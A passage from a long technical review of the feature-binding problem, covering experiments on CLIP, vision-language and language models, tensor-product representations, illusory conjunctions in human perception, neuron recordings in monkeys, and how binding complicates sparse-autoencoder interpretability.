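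Feature superposition is another possible explanation for CLIP's mistakes. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) recorded 24,576 units in CLIP's image encoder while it processed 500 images of coloured shapes. One unit responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. When two features shared many of the most selective units, image vectors for those features tended to be closer together and harder to tell apart. The researchers call the correlation weak. They counted how often a vector lay closest to the average for the wrong feature, which measures confusion between features rather than wrong pairings.

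### Spatial labels in vision-language models

A vision-language model passes the spatial tokens of an image to a language model, which processes them together with text. Because the objects stay at separate positions, the model can bind by location instead of fitting the whole scene into one vector. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found such a mechanism in Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed the model an image of several objects with a caption that described all but one, and the model had to describe the remaining one.

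At the last word of the caption, the hidden state first represented the missing object's location, most clearly around layers 19 and 20. The object's colour and shape became clear a few layers later. This order suggests that the model first computes the location and then uses it to retrieve the features.

The researchers tested this by copying the output of individual attention heads from one image to another. Suppose the first image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption already mentions the red square, so the missing object is the blue circle. In the second image, the objects are swapped, so the missing blue circle is on the left. If a head's output encodes location, copying it from the second image into the first should make the model select the object on the left and answer "red". Heads with this effect were mainly in layers 18 to 21. Other heads,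 mostly in layers 21 to 27, carried the features of the object at the selected location.

A further intervention showed how the second group finds the right patch. Attention compares a query with a key at each position and retrieves more information from positions where the two match well. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the keys at two locations, then used it to swap the location information in two objects' keys, leaving the rest of each key unchanged. When asked for the colour of one object, the model gave the colour of the other in 93% to 99% of cases. The keys therefore contain a location label that is largely independent of the object there.

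The labels were weaker when objects shared features, which is when wrong pairings are most likely. In the shared-feature condition, a three-by-three grid held every combination of three colours and three shapes, while in the distinct condition all nine objects differed in both colour and shape. The researchers then inserted the average hidden state from trials with distinct objects into trials with shared features, matching the trials by the location of the missing object.

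| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The intervention closed about half of the gap, so poor location labels cause some of the errors. Many errors remained even though the intervention supplied the correct location directly. Some of these may arise later, when the model retrieves the features. The experiments covered only one model.

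### Pointing to one object at a time

If shared features cause interference, a model might avoid it by processing objects one at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) first tested for this interference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Objects with the same colour or the same shape had partly similar vectors, as a factorised code would produce. The similarities between all the objects correlated at 0.93 with those expected from a factorised code, and at 0.63 with those expected if every combination of features had an unrelated vector. When the model searched for a particular coloured letter, such as a green T, it gave more attention to green letters and to Ts than to letters with neither feature.

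The researchers then fine-tuned one version of the model to answer immediately and another to point to each object first, by writing its coordinates and then its colour and shape. In the search task, each image contained 50 letters, and the training images had either one target or none. Both versions became almost perfect at finding a single target. With more targets, which should make the task easier, the version that answered immediately got worse, while the pointing version remained accurate. Pointing also reduced attention to the distractors.

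In the counting task, training images had at most ten objects and test images had 11 to 15. The pointing version still counted well, while the immediate version's accuracy fell to 0%. This is a less direct test of binding because the immediate version had never produced an answer above ten during fine-tuning, whereas the pointing version numbered each object as it went, so its last label was the count.

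Longer answers alone do not explain the improvement, because the model did less well when Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the coordinates with dots or put each description before its coordinates. They also studied Molmo-7B, whose developers had already trained it to point. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention moved to the corresponding object, although its training did not directly require this. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates. The most influential heads were all in layer 19. Similar heads emerged in Qwen2.5-VL, and disabling a few of them reduced accuracy substantially, while disabling random heads had little effect.

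The study's conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors holds for the artificial search task but not for images in general. With photographs, pointing helped the model count larger numbers of objects, but with or without pointing, the model had difficulty even with numbers that had appeared in training. Pointing also needed labelled examples that listed every object in turn, which are hard to produce for a wide range of tasks. Where pointing works, it has the same advantage as Rosenblatt's feedback scheme, because the network deals with one object at a time.

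Questions about photographs have a further problem, because a model may be able to answer them without the image. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, asked six models 500 questions about how parts and wholes relate, each with three options. In a typical question, the model must choose the statement that correctly relates a man to his trousers, and one wrong option is that the trousers are wearing the man. The models answered 66% to 95% correctly when a plain grey image replaced the photograph. Colour questions were a better test. Three of the models scored 56% to 83% on them, and the real image improved their accuracy by 18 to 39 percentage points. Even three more recent models answered only 40% to 51% of questions about spatial relations correctly, where guessing would give 33%.

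### Labels for pairs in language models

Text gives each word its own position, so a language model can also label items without merging them. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in LLaMA and Pythia models in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* In their main task, the model is given a text in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and it has to name the city where one of them lives.

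They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, called a binding ID, and adds a vector for it to the hidden states of both members. If *f* stands for a word's own content and *b* for the ID, the hidden states are roughly:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Person | *f*(Alice) + *b*<sub>person</sub>(0) | *f*(Bob) + *b*<sub>person</sub>(1) |
| Country | *f*(France) + *b*<sub>country</sub>(0) | *f*(Thailand) + *b*<sub>country</sub>(1) |

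To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with the same ID as Bob, which is Thailand, and then gives its capital.

This account predicts that a researcher can replace a word's content without breaking its binding. Feng and Steinhardt took the hidden states at the first country in another text and inserted them at "France". The model then associated Alice with the new country, and its answers about Bob did not change. The account also predicts that the words' exact positions do not matter. When they swapped the position information of the two people or of the two countries, the model's answers changed very little.

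The most direct test swapped the IDs themselves. The researchers could not isolate a single ID vector, but they could estimate the difference between two of them. They subtracted the hidden state of the first country from that of the second and averaged the result over 500 samples, so that the names of the countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second exchanges their IDs. They used the same procedure for the people. The table gives accuracy according to the original text in LLaMA-30b:

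| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Either swap alone reversed the pairing almost completely, and the two together restored it. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The IDs are not specific to one task. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the IDs, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). They then added differences estimated from other tasks. Differences from a task about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 71%, and differences from a task about fruit restored it to 80%, compared with 88% for differences from the original task. The model could not tell pairs apart if their IDs were too similar. Swapping IDs had a more reliable effect in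 larger models, but models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

Like additive matrix binding, these IDs would not solve the red square problem in a single layer. The sum of the four hidden states in the example would be the same if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. The method works because each word keeps its own hidden state. A top-k model could use the same method if its sparse code at each position could represent both the word and its ID, or if a dense hidden state carried the ID past the top-k layers, as *Sparse Transformer* would allow.

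Later work tested longer lists, where a label based on order becomes less reliable. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found three ways of retrieving a bound word. One finds the group by its place in the list, another by the word in the question, and the last by a pointer to the answer itself. The researchers separated them with pairs of texts such as these:

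| Place in list | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

Each pair consists of a person and what that person loves. The original question is about Tim, so the answer is "tea". The second is about Ann, so its answer is "pie". The researchers copied the hidden state at the last word of the second text into the original, just before the model retrieved its answer. If that state encodes a place in the list, the model should now answer "jam", which is second in the original. If it encodes Ann's name, the model should answer "ale", and if it contains a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

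In lists of 20 groups, the model's answers for the first and last groups depended almost entirely on position in the list. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the model's other answers came from groups near the correct one, much as broadly tuned conjunctive units confuse items that are close together. The other two mechanisms are more precise and help correct these errors.

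The pointer exists because tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state at "Tim" cannot contain information about tea, although the one at "tea" can contain information about Tim. Answering who loves tea therefore takes an extra step from "tea" back to "Tim". To check that the copied state held a pointer and not the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original. The model did not answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. It did answer "cod" when they copied the state one layer later, after retrieval.

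A simple formula that combined the three mechanisms predicted the models' answers well, scoring 0.95 on average on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. A formula that used only the exact place in the list scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely. Filler text between the groups weakened the mechanism based on the word in the question. After 10,000 tokens of filler, information about place had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

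This is consistent with the finding that exact word positions hardly matter, because a group can remain second in a list even if a researcher changes the position information of its words. The results show that a label that works for two pairs can become ambiguous with 20, even when the words have separate hidden states.

### Do trained networks bind by multiplication?

Researchers can test a trained network for two properties of Smolensky's tensor products. The vector for a whole structure should be a sum with one term for each binding, and the same multiplicative rule should produce every term from its filler and role. A network could have the first property without the second, for example by memorising a separate term for each combination of filler and role.

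McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, developed a method to test recurrent networks that encoded a sequence of up to six digits as one vector, from which a decoder reproduced the sequence. They chose a set of roles, such as position from the left, and learned a vector for each digit and each role. They then summed the tensor products of each digit's vector with its role's vector and applied a linear transformation to approximate the network's vector. If the original decoder could reproduce the sequence from this approximation, they took this as evidence that the network used a similar code.

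For networks that read from left to right, the approximation worked more than 99% of the time when each role specified a digit's position from both ends. It worked 87% of the time with position from the left alone and 11% with position from the right alone. For networks that processed digits in a tree structure, the approximation needed roles based on the tree. No set of roles worked well for networks that read in both directions, but those networks were also less accurate at the task itself (83%).

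The same method gave much weaker results for four networks that encoded real sentences. An approximation that ignored word order was usually almost as good as one that included it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks' training tasks, unlike reproducing a sequence, did not require a robust representation of structure.

The success with digits supports the first claim better than the second. If the learned vectors for digits and roles are linearly independent, the linear transformation can assign any vector to each digit-role pair, whether or not the network follows a multiplicative rule. Training also covered nearly every digit at nearly every position, so the method did not test whether the code extends to new pairs. In CLIP, the first claim can hold without the second, since scene vectors are close to sums of object vectors but no simple rule predicts the vectors for new objects.

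The quadratic probe for DINOv2 provides some evidence of a common rule. Huang and colleagues built a version that reused its weights, so that every red object shared the same colour weights and every square the same shape weights. If *z* is the summary token, the score for a red square depends on

(*U*<sub>red</sub> *z*) · (*V*<sub>square</sub> *z*),

where *U*<sub>red</sub> and *V*<sub>square</sub> are the learned weight matrices. This version used a sixth of the parameters and lost only 2.4 bits of binding information. The pairing information therefore has a regular structure across colours and shapes. But the multiplication happens in the probe, after the model has produced its vector. If the summary token contained a tensor product in an easily readable form, each conjunctive unit would be available to a linear probe, and the linear probe found almost no pairing information beyond the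 features.

Uselis and colleagues tested for products in the representation itself, using the encoders they had trained from scratch. They tried to predict the vector for a scene with three formulas. The first added a vector for each colour and shape. The second also added a product for each object:

*v*<sub>1</sub>(red) × *v*<sub>1</sub>(square) + *v*<sub>2</sub>(blue) × *v*<sub>2</sub>(triangle).

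Here × multiplies vectors element by element, as in Gayler's method, and the subscripts show that each object has its own set of vectors. The third formula replaced this sum with a single product of all four vectors.

All three formulas predicted which features were present, but the first failed to identify the objects in new combinations. Formulas that used products solved this problem, and the single product of all four vectors worked best, especially when there were many possible objects. Across about 500 trained models, those better at recognising new objects also tended to fit this formula better. When applied to CLIP and DINOv2, the formula predicted the features but almost none of the objects.

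This is good evidence that multiplication can help a network bind new combinations, although it is correlational and comes from a test with only two ordered objects. It does not show that the encoders learned Smolensky's method, which, like Plate's, binds each item separately and then adds the results, as in the second formula. The third formula, which fits better, multiplies features of different objects together, so the red square has no product term of its own that a later layer could unbind.

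## Evidence from perception and from recordings of neurons

The cortex works under constraints like those of a top-k layer, so it has a similar risk of ambiguity. Its neurons compete through inhibition, only a small share of them fire strongly at once, and most scenes contain several objects.

Part of the visual system also resembles a factorised code. Some neurons in the monkey visual areas V2 and V4 respond to an object's orientation whatever its colour, and others to its colour whatever its shape. In the earliest areas, each neuron responds to only a small patch of the visual field (its receptive field), so objects in different places drive different neurons. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, explain that this separation weakens because receptive fields grow at each later stage. In V4 they are typically several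 degrees wide near the centre of gaze (a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length). In the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for object recognition, they can cover the whole central visual field. Several objects then drive the same neurons.

### Colours that move to the wrong letter

If this ambiguity reaches perception, people should sometimes see the right features in the wrong combinations. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people normally avoid such errors by attending to objects one at a time. Features attended at the same moment become parts of one object. When a display is too brief, or another task too demanding, for people to do this, features of different objects may recombine. *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Schmidt, 1982) calls these errors illusory conjunctions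 and gives the example of a green rose in a red vase.

Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes one of Treisman and Schmidt's experiments in detail. People briefly saw three coloured letters in a row, with a black digit at either end. They had to report the digits first, which drew attention away from the individual letters, and then say whether a particular coloured letter had been present. If the target was a red N, the three kinds of display and the share of "yes" answers were:

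| Example display | What could cause a wrong "yes" | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Red N, green X, blue S | (the target is present) | 68% |
| Green N, red X, blue S | Misperceived feature or wrong pairing | 35% |
| Green N, brown X, blue S | Misperceived feature only | 22% |

The difference of 13 percentage points is the evidence that people paired colours and letters wrongly. If misperceived features cause false alarms equally often in both displays, people saw an illusory red N on about 17% of the trials where one was possible. If they had assigned the colours to the three letters at random, they would have put red on the N a third of the time. People therefore kept some information about the pairings, or attended to some of the letters.

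In another of the experiments, four coloured shapes appeared between the digits, and a marker then showed which shape to describe. People described it with a feature of another shape more often than with a feature absent from the display. This difference disappeared when there was no digit task.

Prinzmetal's experiments show that wrong pairings depend on how the visual system groups a scene. Twelve people looked for a plus sign in two rows of circles shown for about 80 milliseconds on average. Some displays contained a vertical line in one circle and a horizontal line in another, which could combine into an illusory plus. People reported a plus 22% of the time when the lines were in the same row and 15% when they were in different rows, although the distance between the lines was the same. With two parallel lines, which cannot form a plus, the rates were 7% and 5%. Five people remarked without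 prompting that they had sometimes seen more than one plus or more than two lines, so at least some of the errors seem to have been perceptual rather than guesses.

### Does attention prevent the errors?

Navon and Ehrlich point out in *Illusory conjunctions* (1995) that when Treisman and Schmidt removed the digit task, they also changed how long the display lasted, how certain people were of the target's location and how soon they could report it. These other changes weaken the evidence that removing the task provides for the role of attention.

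Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, argue that many reported illusory conjunctions are due to crowding, in which neighbouring items interfere with one another away from the centre of gaze. They attribute most or all colour mix-ups between nearby letters to this interference. These errors occur even when the display lasts 15 seconds and there is no second task. Errors between distant letters usually require a brief display and a competing task, so they are better evidence for Treisman's theory.

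Even the distant errors don't fit the theory neatly. If features mix within the region that attention covers, errors should occur only when both letters lie between the digits. Cohen and Ivry reported roughly this pattern in 1989. But when Henderson and McClelland repeated the experiment with 18 people, the location of the other letter hardly mattered. Errors were common when the target letter lay right beside a digit, on the side nearer the centre of gaze. Henderson and McClelland propose that attention to a digit casts a "shadow" over the target, which weakens its processing and lets in colour from elsewhere in the display.

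Memory may also contribute to the errors, since people had to remember the letter while they reported the digits. In one experiment, the errors vanished when people reported the letter first, but this order might also have led them to attend less to the digits. In a later experiment, people learned the order from a cue that appeared only after the display had gone. Reporting the letter first then reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

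Some evidence that attention plays a role in binding does not depend on brief displays. Reynolds and Desimone describe a patient, R.M., whose strokes had damaged both parietal lobes, which are thought to help direct attention. R.M. often mixed up the colours and identities of two letters, even after looking at them for up to 10 seconds. Disturbing information about location does not seem to be enough to make such errors common. Eye movements distort where people see brief flashes, yet Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019), in *The eye that binds*, found at most a small rise in illusory conjunctions, confined to letters that appeared during the movement and near central vision.

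### How attention changes a neuron's response

Recordings from monkeys suggest how attention could remove the ambiguity. Reynolds and colleagues placed two stimuli inside the receptive field of a V2 or V4 neuron. While the monkey attended elsewhere, the neuron's response to the pair was a weighted average of its responses to each stimulus alone. For example, a neuron that fires 40 times a second for one stimulus and 10 for the other would fire 25 times a second for the pair if the weights were equal. When the monkey attended to one stimulus, the other had almost no influence, so this neuron would fire about 40 or 10 times a second, depending on which stimulus the monkey attended to.

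Averaging alone does not solve the binding problem, because in a factorised code an equally weighted average, like a sum, stays the same when two objects swap colours. But if the monkey attends to the square, the colour neurons respond to its colour and the shape neurons to its shape, so all the strong responses belong to one object. Rosenblatt had hoped for the same effect from feedback, and vision-language models that point to each object in turn seem to benefit in a similar way.

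Desimone and Duncan proposed that signals from outside the visual cortex bias the competition towards the attended object. In support of this, V2 and V4 neurons fired 30% to 40% more when a monkey attended to their receptive field, even when it was empty. Brain scans of people showed a similar pattern, in which nearby stimuli suppressed one another's responses in the human counterpart of V4 and attention to one of them removed most of the suppression. There was little suppression in the primary visual cortex, where receptive fields rarely contain more than one stimulus.

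The size of attention's effect on neurons varies with the task. In the motion area MT, Treue and Maunsell found large effects, while Seidemann and Newsome found much smaller ones. Selecting an object by attention also requires some way to specify it, such as its location, and gives an unambiguous description of only one object at a time.

### Binding by synchrony

Von der Malsburg's 1981 proposal would let the same neurons represent several items at once. Each neuron's firing rate would indicate how strongly its feature is present, and the timing of its spikes would indicate the item to which the feature belongs. Neurons for one item would fire within a few milliseconds of each other, and neurons for another item at different times. In the red square example, the spike times in milliseconds might be:

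| Unit | Red square and blue triangle | Red triangle and blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0, 20, 40 | 0, 20, 40 |
| Blue | 10, 30, 50 | 10, 30, 50 |
| Square | 0, 20, 40 | 10, 30, 50 |
| Triangle | 10, 30, 50 | 0, 20, 40 |

Every unit fires three times in both scenes, so a later layer that only counts spikes cannot tell the scenes apart. A layer that detects which units fire together can, because "red" fires with "square" in one scene and with "triangle" in the other. A unit can join a different group a moment later, so a new combination does not need a new unit. However, the length of the cycle limits the number of items. If each item needs its own 5-millisecond window, a 20-millisecond cycle has room for four.

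Eckhorn and colleagues in 1988, and Gray, Singer and colleagues in 1989, applied the idea of binding by synchrony to neurons that represent simple features in the primary visual cortex. Singer's laboratory and others reported that these neurons can fire in synchrony, and that the amount of synchrony changes with stimulus properties that affect grouping. Shadlen and Movshon reviewed this evidence in *Synchrony Unbound* (1999) and judged it largely indirect, with no proven relevance to binding.

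Shadlen and Movshon's most basic objection is that synchrony could signal a grouping but does not explain how the brain finds it. When several arrows overlap, for example, two edges of the same colour may line up and still belong to different arrows. Each neuron in the primary visual cortex responds to too small a part of the scene to determine which edges belong together. Higher areas might determine this and send the result back, but Shadlen and Movshon see no use in that and consider the known feedback connections too crude to synchronise exactly the right neurons.

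Shadlen and Movshon also doubted that a receiving neuron could recognise meaningful synchrony. If a neuron has ten inputs that each fire randomly 10 times a second, four spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds of each other only about once a second by chance, so a detector could treat such a group as meaningful. But a cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it emits. If it receives 300 for each one and emits 10 a second, about 15 spikes arrive every 5 milliseconds even without synchrony. A window of a millisecond or less would make chance coincidences rarer, but Shadlen and Movshon knew of no evidence that cortical neurons can respond selectively to such precise timing.

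They concede that the code could work if activity were sparse enough, but argue that there would then be no binding problem to solve. The second claim is unconvincing because the red square example has only four active units and is still ambiguous.

Advocates of synchrony emphasise that simultaneous spikes are especially effective at driving neurons that detect coincidences. Shadlen and Movshon answer that a neuron that detects coincidences among particular inputs is just another conjunctive unit, and the theory was meant to avoid needing one for every combination. This is a serious difficulty for explaining how other neurons read the code, but synchrony can still be useful. A "red and square" detector that ignores timing would respond to a red triangle beside a blue square, while one that requires coincident spikes would not.

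The dispute has continued in work on language and reasoning, where the items to bind are often new. Feldman argued in 2013 that only labels such as synchrony are flexible enough for new bindings. In *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding*, van der Velde and de Kamps (2015) argue instead that only models with dedicated connection structures can turn a binding into behaviour.

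### Conjunctive cells as a sufficient answer

Riesenhuber and Poggio think the binding problem is overstated. In *Are Cortical Models Really Bound by the “Binding Problem”?* (1999), they argue that a hierarchy of conjunctive cells can recognise objects without synchrony or any other special binding mechanism. Cells at each successive stage respond to more complex combinations of features and tolerate larger changes in position.

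Riesenhuber and Poggio (1999), in *Hierarchical models of object recognition in cortex*, found their model of this hierarchy consistent with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex. The model depends on how a cell combines its inputs. Suppose a cell's inputs measure how well the image matches a corner at three positions, and the matches are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. A cell that adds them responds with 1.2. Its response rises to 1.6 if another object raises the last match to 0.5, and three poor matches of 0.4 would also give 1.2. A cell that takes only the largest input responds with 0.9 with or without the other object, and with 0.4 to the three poor matches. Clutter therefore changes this cell's response only when it contains a better match.

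The maximum preserves a feature that an earlier cell has detected but discards its position, so the model has to form conjunctions such as "red and square" first, while receptive fields are still small. Shadlen and Movshon make the related point that a population representing both colour and orientation at each location doesn't need an enormous set of conjunctive cells, because location already links the two features. They consider this a much easier problem than grouping the parts of a large, partly hidden object.

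This position is plausible for familiar objects, and it agrees with Mel and Fiser's finding that small sets of simple conjunctions can identify words in clutter. Illusory conjunctions limit how far it extends, because people in those experiments mispair arbitrarily combined colours and letters even when each display contains only a few items. Conjunctive cells may be enough for well-learned objects, while arbitrary pairings need attention or some other mechanism as well.

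### Two offers in one population of neurons

Recordings by Johnston and colleagues show how much conjunctive coding there is in brain areas that must keep two items apart. Six macaques chose between two gambles, one on each side of a screen. Each gamble offered a 0% to 100% chance of winning either 0.165 or 0.240 millilitres of juice. Each appeared for 400 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 600 milliseconds. Both then reappeared, and the monkey chose one by looking at it for 200 milliseconds. To choose well, the monkey had to link each value to the correct side.

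Johnston and colleagues recorded 929 neurons in five brain regions involved in reward. To estimate how much each monkey valued an offer, they used a model that predicted 87% to 95% of choices. They then tested whether a neuron's response to value only shifted up or down with the side of the offer, or changed in a way that depended on value and side together, which would make it conjunctive.

| Region | Neurons recorded | Best described as conjunctive |
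|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 242 | 12% |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 156 | 12% |
| Pregenual cingulate cortex | 255 | 10% |
| Posterior cingulate cortex | 152 | 19% |
| Ventral striatum | 124 | 13% |

These minorities are enough to change the code of the whole population. As the value of the offer on one side rises, the population's activity moves in a direction that Johnston and colleagues call the value subspace for that side. If the directions for left and right are identical, the population can represent two values but not which side each belongs to. If they are orthogonal (at right angles), the values stay fully separate. In all five regions, the measured directions were less similar than a shared code would predict (*p* < 0.001), but they were still partly aligned in all except the posterior cingulate cortex, hence the term "semi-orthogonal".

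An example with two units shows why partial separation can be enough. Suppose each point of value on the left adds (1, 0) to the activity, and each point on the right adds (0.6, 0.8). Offers worth 3 on the left and 1 on the right give (3.6, 0.8), while the reverse gives (2.8, 2.4). A later layer can recover both values exactly if there is no noise. The shared component also helps with generalisation. A readout trained to estimate the value of left offers from the first unit will still rank right offers correctly, because that unit's activity rises by 0.6 for each point of value on the right. If the right side added (0, 1) instead, the first unit would not respond to right offers, so this readout could not rank them. If both sides added (1, 0), the readout would generalise perfectly, but both pairs of offers would give (4, 0), and a later layer could not tell them apart.

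The recordings fit the trade-off that Johnston and colleagues derived between wrong pairings and poor generalisation. The conjunctive part of the population code was large enough to predict better-than-chance binding of value to side in every region except the ventral striatum. That region favoured generalisation, the posterior cingulate cortex favoured binding, and the other three were in between. The researchers tested the predicted generalisation errors directly, but not the predicted rates of wrong pairing. A classifier trained on left offers and tested on right offers had error rates nearly identical to the predicted ones.

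All five regions also encoded the value of the offer on screen and the value of the remembered offer along orthogonal directions, although they encoded a new offer in much the same way whether it came first or second. Recordings from monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex show a similar rearrangement at a later stage, when representations of the chosen and unchosen options move into orthogonal subspaces once a decision is possible.

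Some evidence suggests that this code guides behaviour. An earlier version of the study, *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (2023), reported that monkeys chose the worse offer 13% to 18% of the time, and did so more often in sessions where the two directions were more alike. The correlations were only 0.15 to 0.21, or 2% to 4% of the variance, and appeared in the delay after an offer but not while it was on screen.

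In the later version, which examined single trials in 12 sessions, Johnston and colleagues trained a decoder to identify the side with the better offer, using only trials where the monkey chose that offer. When the monkey chose the worse offer, the decoder's evidence for the correct side was weaker in the orbitofrontal cortex (*p* = 0.04) and posterior cingulate cortex (*p* < 0.001), but not in the pregenual cingulate cortex (*p* = 0.36). A decoder for whether the first or second offer was better showed no such change. This pattern fits a wrong pairing of value and side. But because the monkey always chose the better side in the training trials, the decoder may have detected the upcoming choice instead.

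The population code separated the two offers poorly by side when both were high or both were low, so the monkeys were also predicted to make more mistakes on these trials. They did, even when the difference in expected value was the same.

The recordings show how a population of neurons can keep a pairing, but not how the visual system first groups the features that belong together in a crowded scene, which is the hardest part of visual binding. The offers in this task appeared one at a time and on different sides, so the monkey's brain received each value already separated from the other.

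## How binding affects the search for interpretable features

Researchers who study a trained network's activations can lose track of which features belong together, even if the network has kept that information. One widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers treat each direction as a feature, so the result is a short list of features, typically a few dozen out of many thousands.

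A list of active features can omit which property belongs to which object, as the four units do in the red square example. *From superposition to sparse codes* reports that in an image model, the vector for an elephant beside a pink ball is close to "elephant" plus "pink ball", and the vector for a pink elephant is close to "elephant" plus "pink". If such sums were exact, an elephant beside a pink ball and a pink elephant beside a ball would both give "elephant" + "pink" + "ball", so the list would fit either scene. Because the sums are only approximate, the activation can still contain a small part that encodes the conjunction, as it does in CLIP, but a list of separate features omits that part.

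Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, measured this kind of loss in three language models. They were interested in safety monitors, which would need to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". Their test sentences had two participants, such as a doctor and a nurse, either of whom could be the one acting. Instead of an autoencoder they used the Jacobian lens, which gives each word in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the word more likely in the output. They took the 16 most active directions at the end of each sentence and trained a linear probe to identify a participant's role:

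| Input to the probe | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 98–99% |
| Everything outside the 16 directions | 95–98% |
| Random directions, equal in number | 59–64% |
| The 16 active directions | 57–59% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the short list contained almost none of the role information. The high scores also need caution, because a probe trained on two pairs of participants did worse than chance on a third pair at the same position, even with the full hidden state. It had not found a general signal for "the one acting". The listed directions can also affect the model's answers about roles without revealing the roles. Dawlah and colleagues found that, in one of the three models, removing the ten most active directions at a participant's name reduced accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, with no comparable loss on questions about who the participants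 were.

### One concept, several directions

Wattenberg and Viégas argued in 2024 that binding could distort the list of features as well as leave it incomplete. Suppose a layer uses additive matrix binding to store an ordered pair as *z* = *x* + *Ay*, where *x* and *y* are each the sum of a few of *m* feature vectors. If *A* is a random rotation, the layer has 2*m* nearly perpendicular directions, and an autoencoder trained on *z* will probably learn a feature for each. "Red" then appears as both *v*<sub>red</sub> and *Av*<sub>red</sub>, duplicates that Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A list of three items would produce three copies of each concept.

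Tensor-style binding could produce far more. If the layer holds a compressed outer product of *x* and *y*, with compression π, its activation is

Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub> π(*v*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>),

where *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub> are the strengths of the features in *x* and *y*. Each pair of features now has its own direction, so 1,000 concepts could give a million features, compared with 2,000 under additive binding. Many combinations would be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Features for "inspiring" and "architecture" might be common enough, but "inspiring architecture" might not be. As a possible sign of this proliferation, Wattenberg and Viégas point to an early catalogue of features that had no general feature for English prepositions. It did have one for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in writing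 about poetry.

Some language models add labels called binding IDs to the members of a pair. An ID only has to match its partner's ID and differ from the others, so it could be a new arbitrary vector in every text. An autoencoder would then have no recurring direction to learn, and so no feature for a person to name. Feng and Steinhardt's results make this unlikely for the models they tested, because the average difference between two IDs also worked on new texts. An autoencoder might therefore learn a feature such as "belongs to the second pair", which describes an item's place in the list rather than anything in the world.

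Wattenberg and Viégas presented these arguments as conjectures. The closest test of echo features since then is Zhang and McCoy's *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). They used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects. They approximated six models' sentence vectors by a transformed tensor product of words and roles. For any one role, this transformation turns each word's vector into a direction in the layer, just as a matrix in additive binding does. The 77 occupations therefore have 154 directions, one for each word in each of the two roles. The number of features grows with the square of *m* only if there are as many roles as fillers.

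Zhang and McCoy then built sparse autoencoders from this approximation, with one feature for "actor as subject", another for "actor as object", and so on. These explained 92% to 99% of the variance in the sentence vectors, compared with 97% to 99% for top-k autoencoders trained in the usual way. This shows that a catalogue of echo features describes the activations well, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training finds such a catalogue. The study scored each feature by how often it was more active on a sentence with its concept than on one without it, and the trained top-k autoencoders scored 73% to 98%. But a single "actor" feature that ignored the role would score about 99% as a detector of "actor as subject", because only about one in 77 of the other sentences has an actor as its object.

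Two other results give better support for echoes. Zhang and McCoy built probes for subjects and objects from the same set of word vectors, and these worked about as well as probes trained separately for each role. In an exploratory experiment, the approximation also extended to word-role pairs that were absent from its training. Both results suggest that a common rule relates each word's two directions, at least in sentences with three fixed slots.

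A routine check for redundant features would miss such duplicates. Like earlier work, *Tree SAE* (2026) treats high cosine similarity between features as a sign that they represent the same information. An echo is nearly perpendicular to its original, so their similarity would be close to zero. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking instead for a single linear transformation that matches up many pairs of features with the same meaning.

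### Why a good detector may steer badly

Researchers also use feature directions to steer a model, by adding a direction to its hidden state or subtracting it. Echo features could make the best direction for detecting a concept differ from the best one for steering. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, a layer adds information about the previous word to each word's hidden state:

*t*′<sub>i</sub> = *t*<sub>i</sub> + *At*<sub>i−1</sub>.

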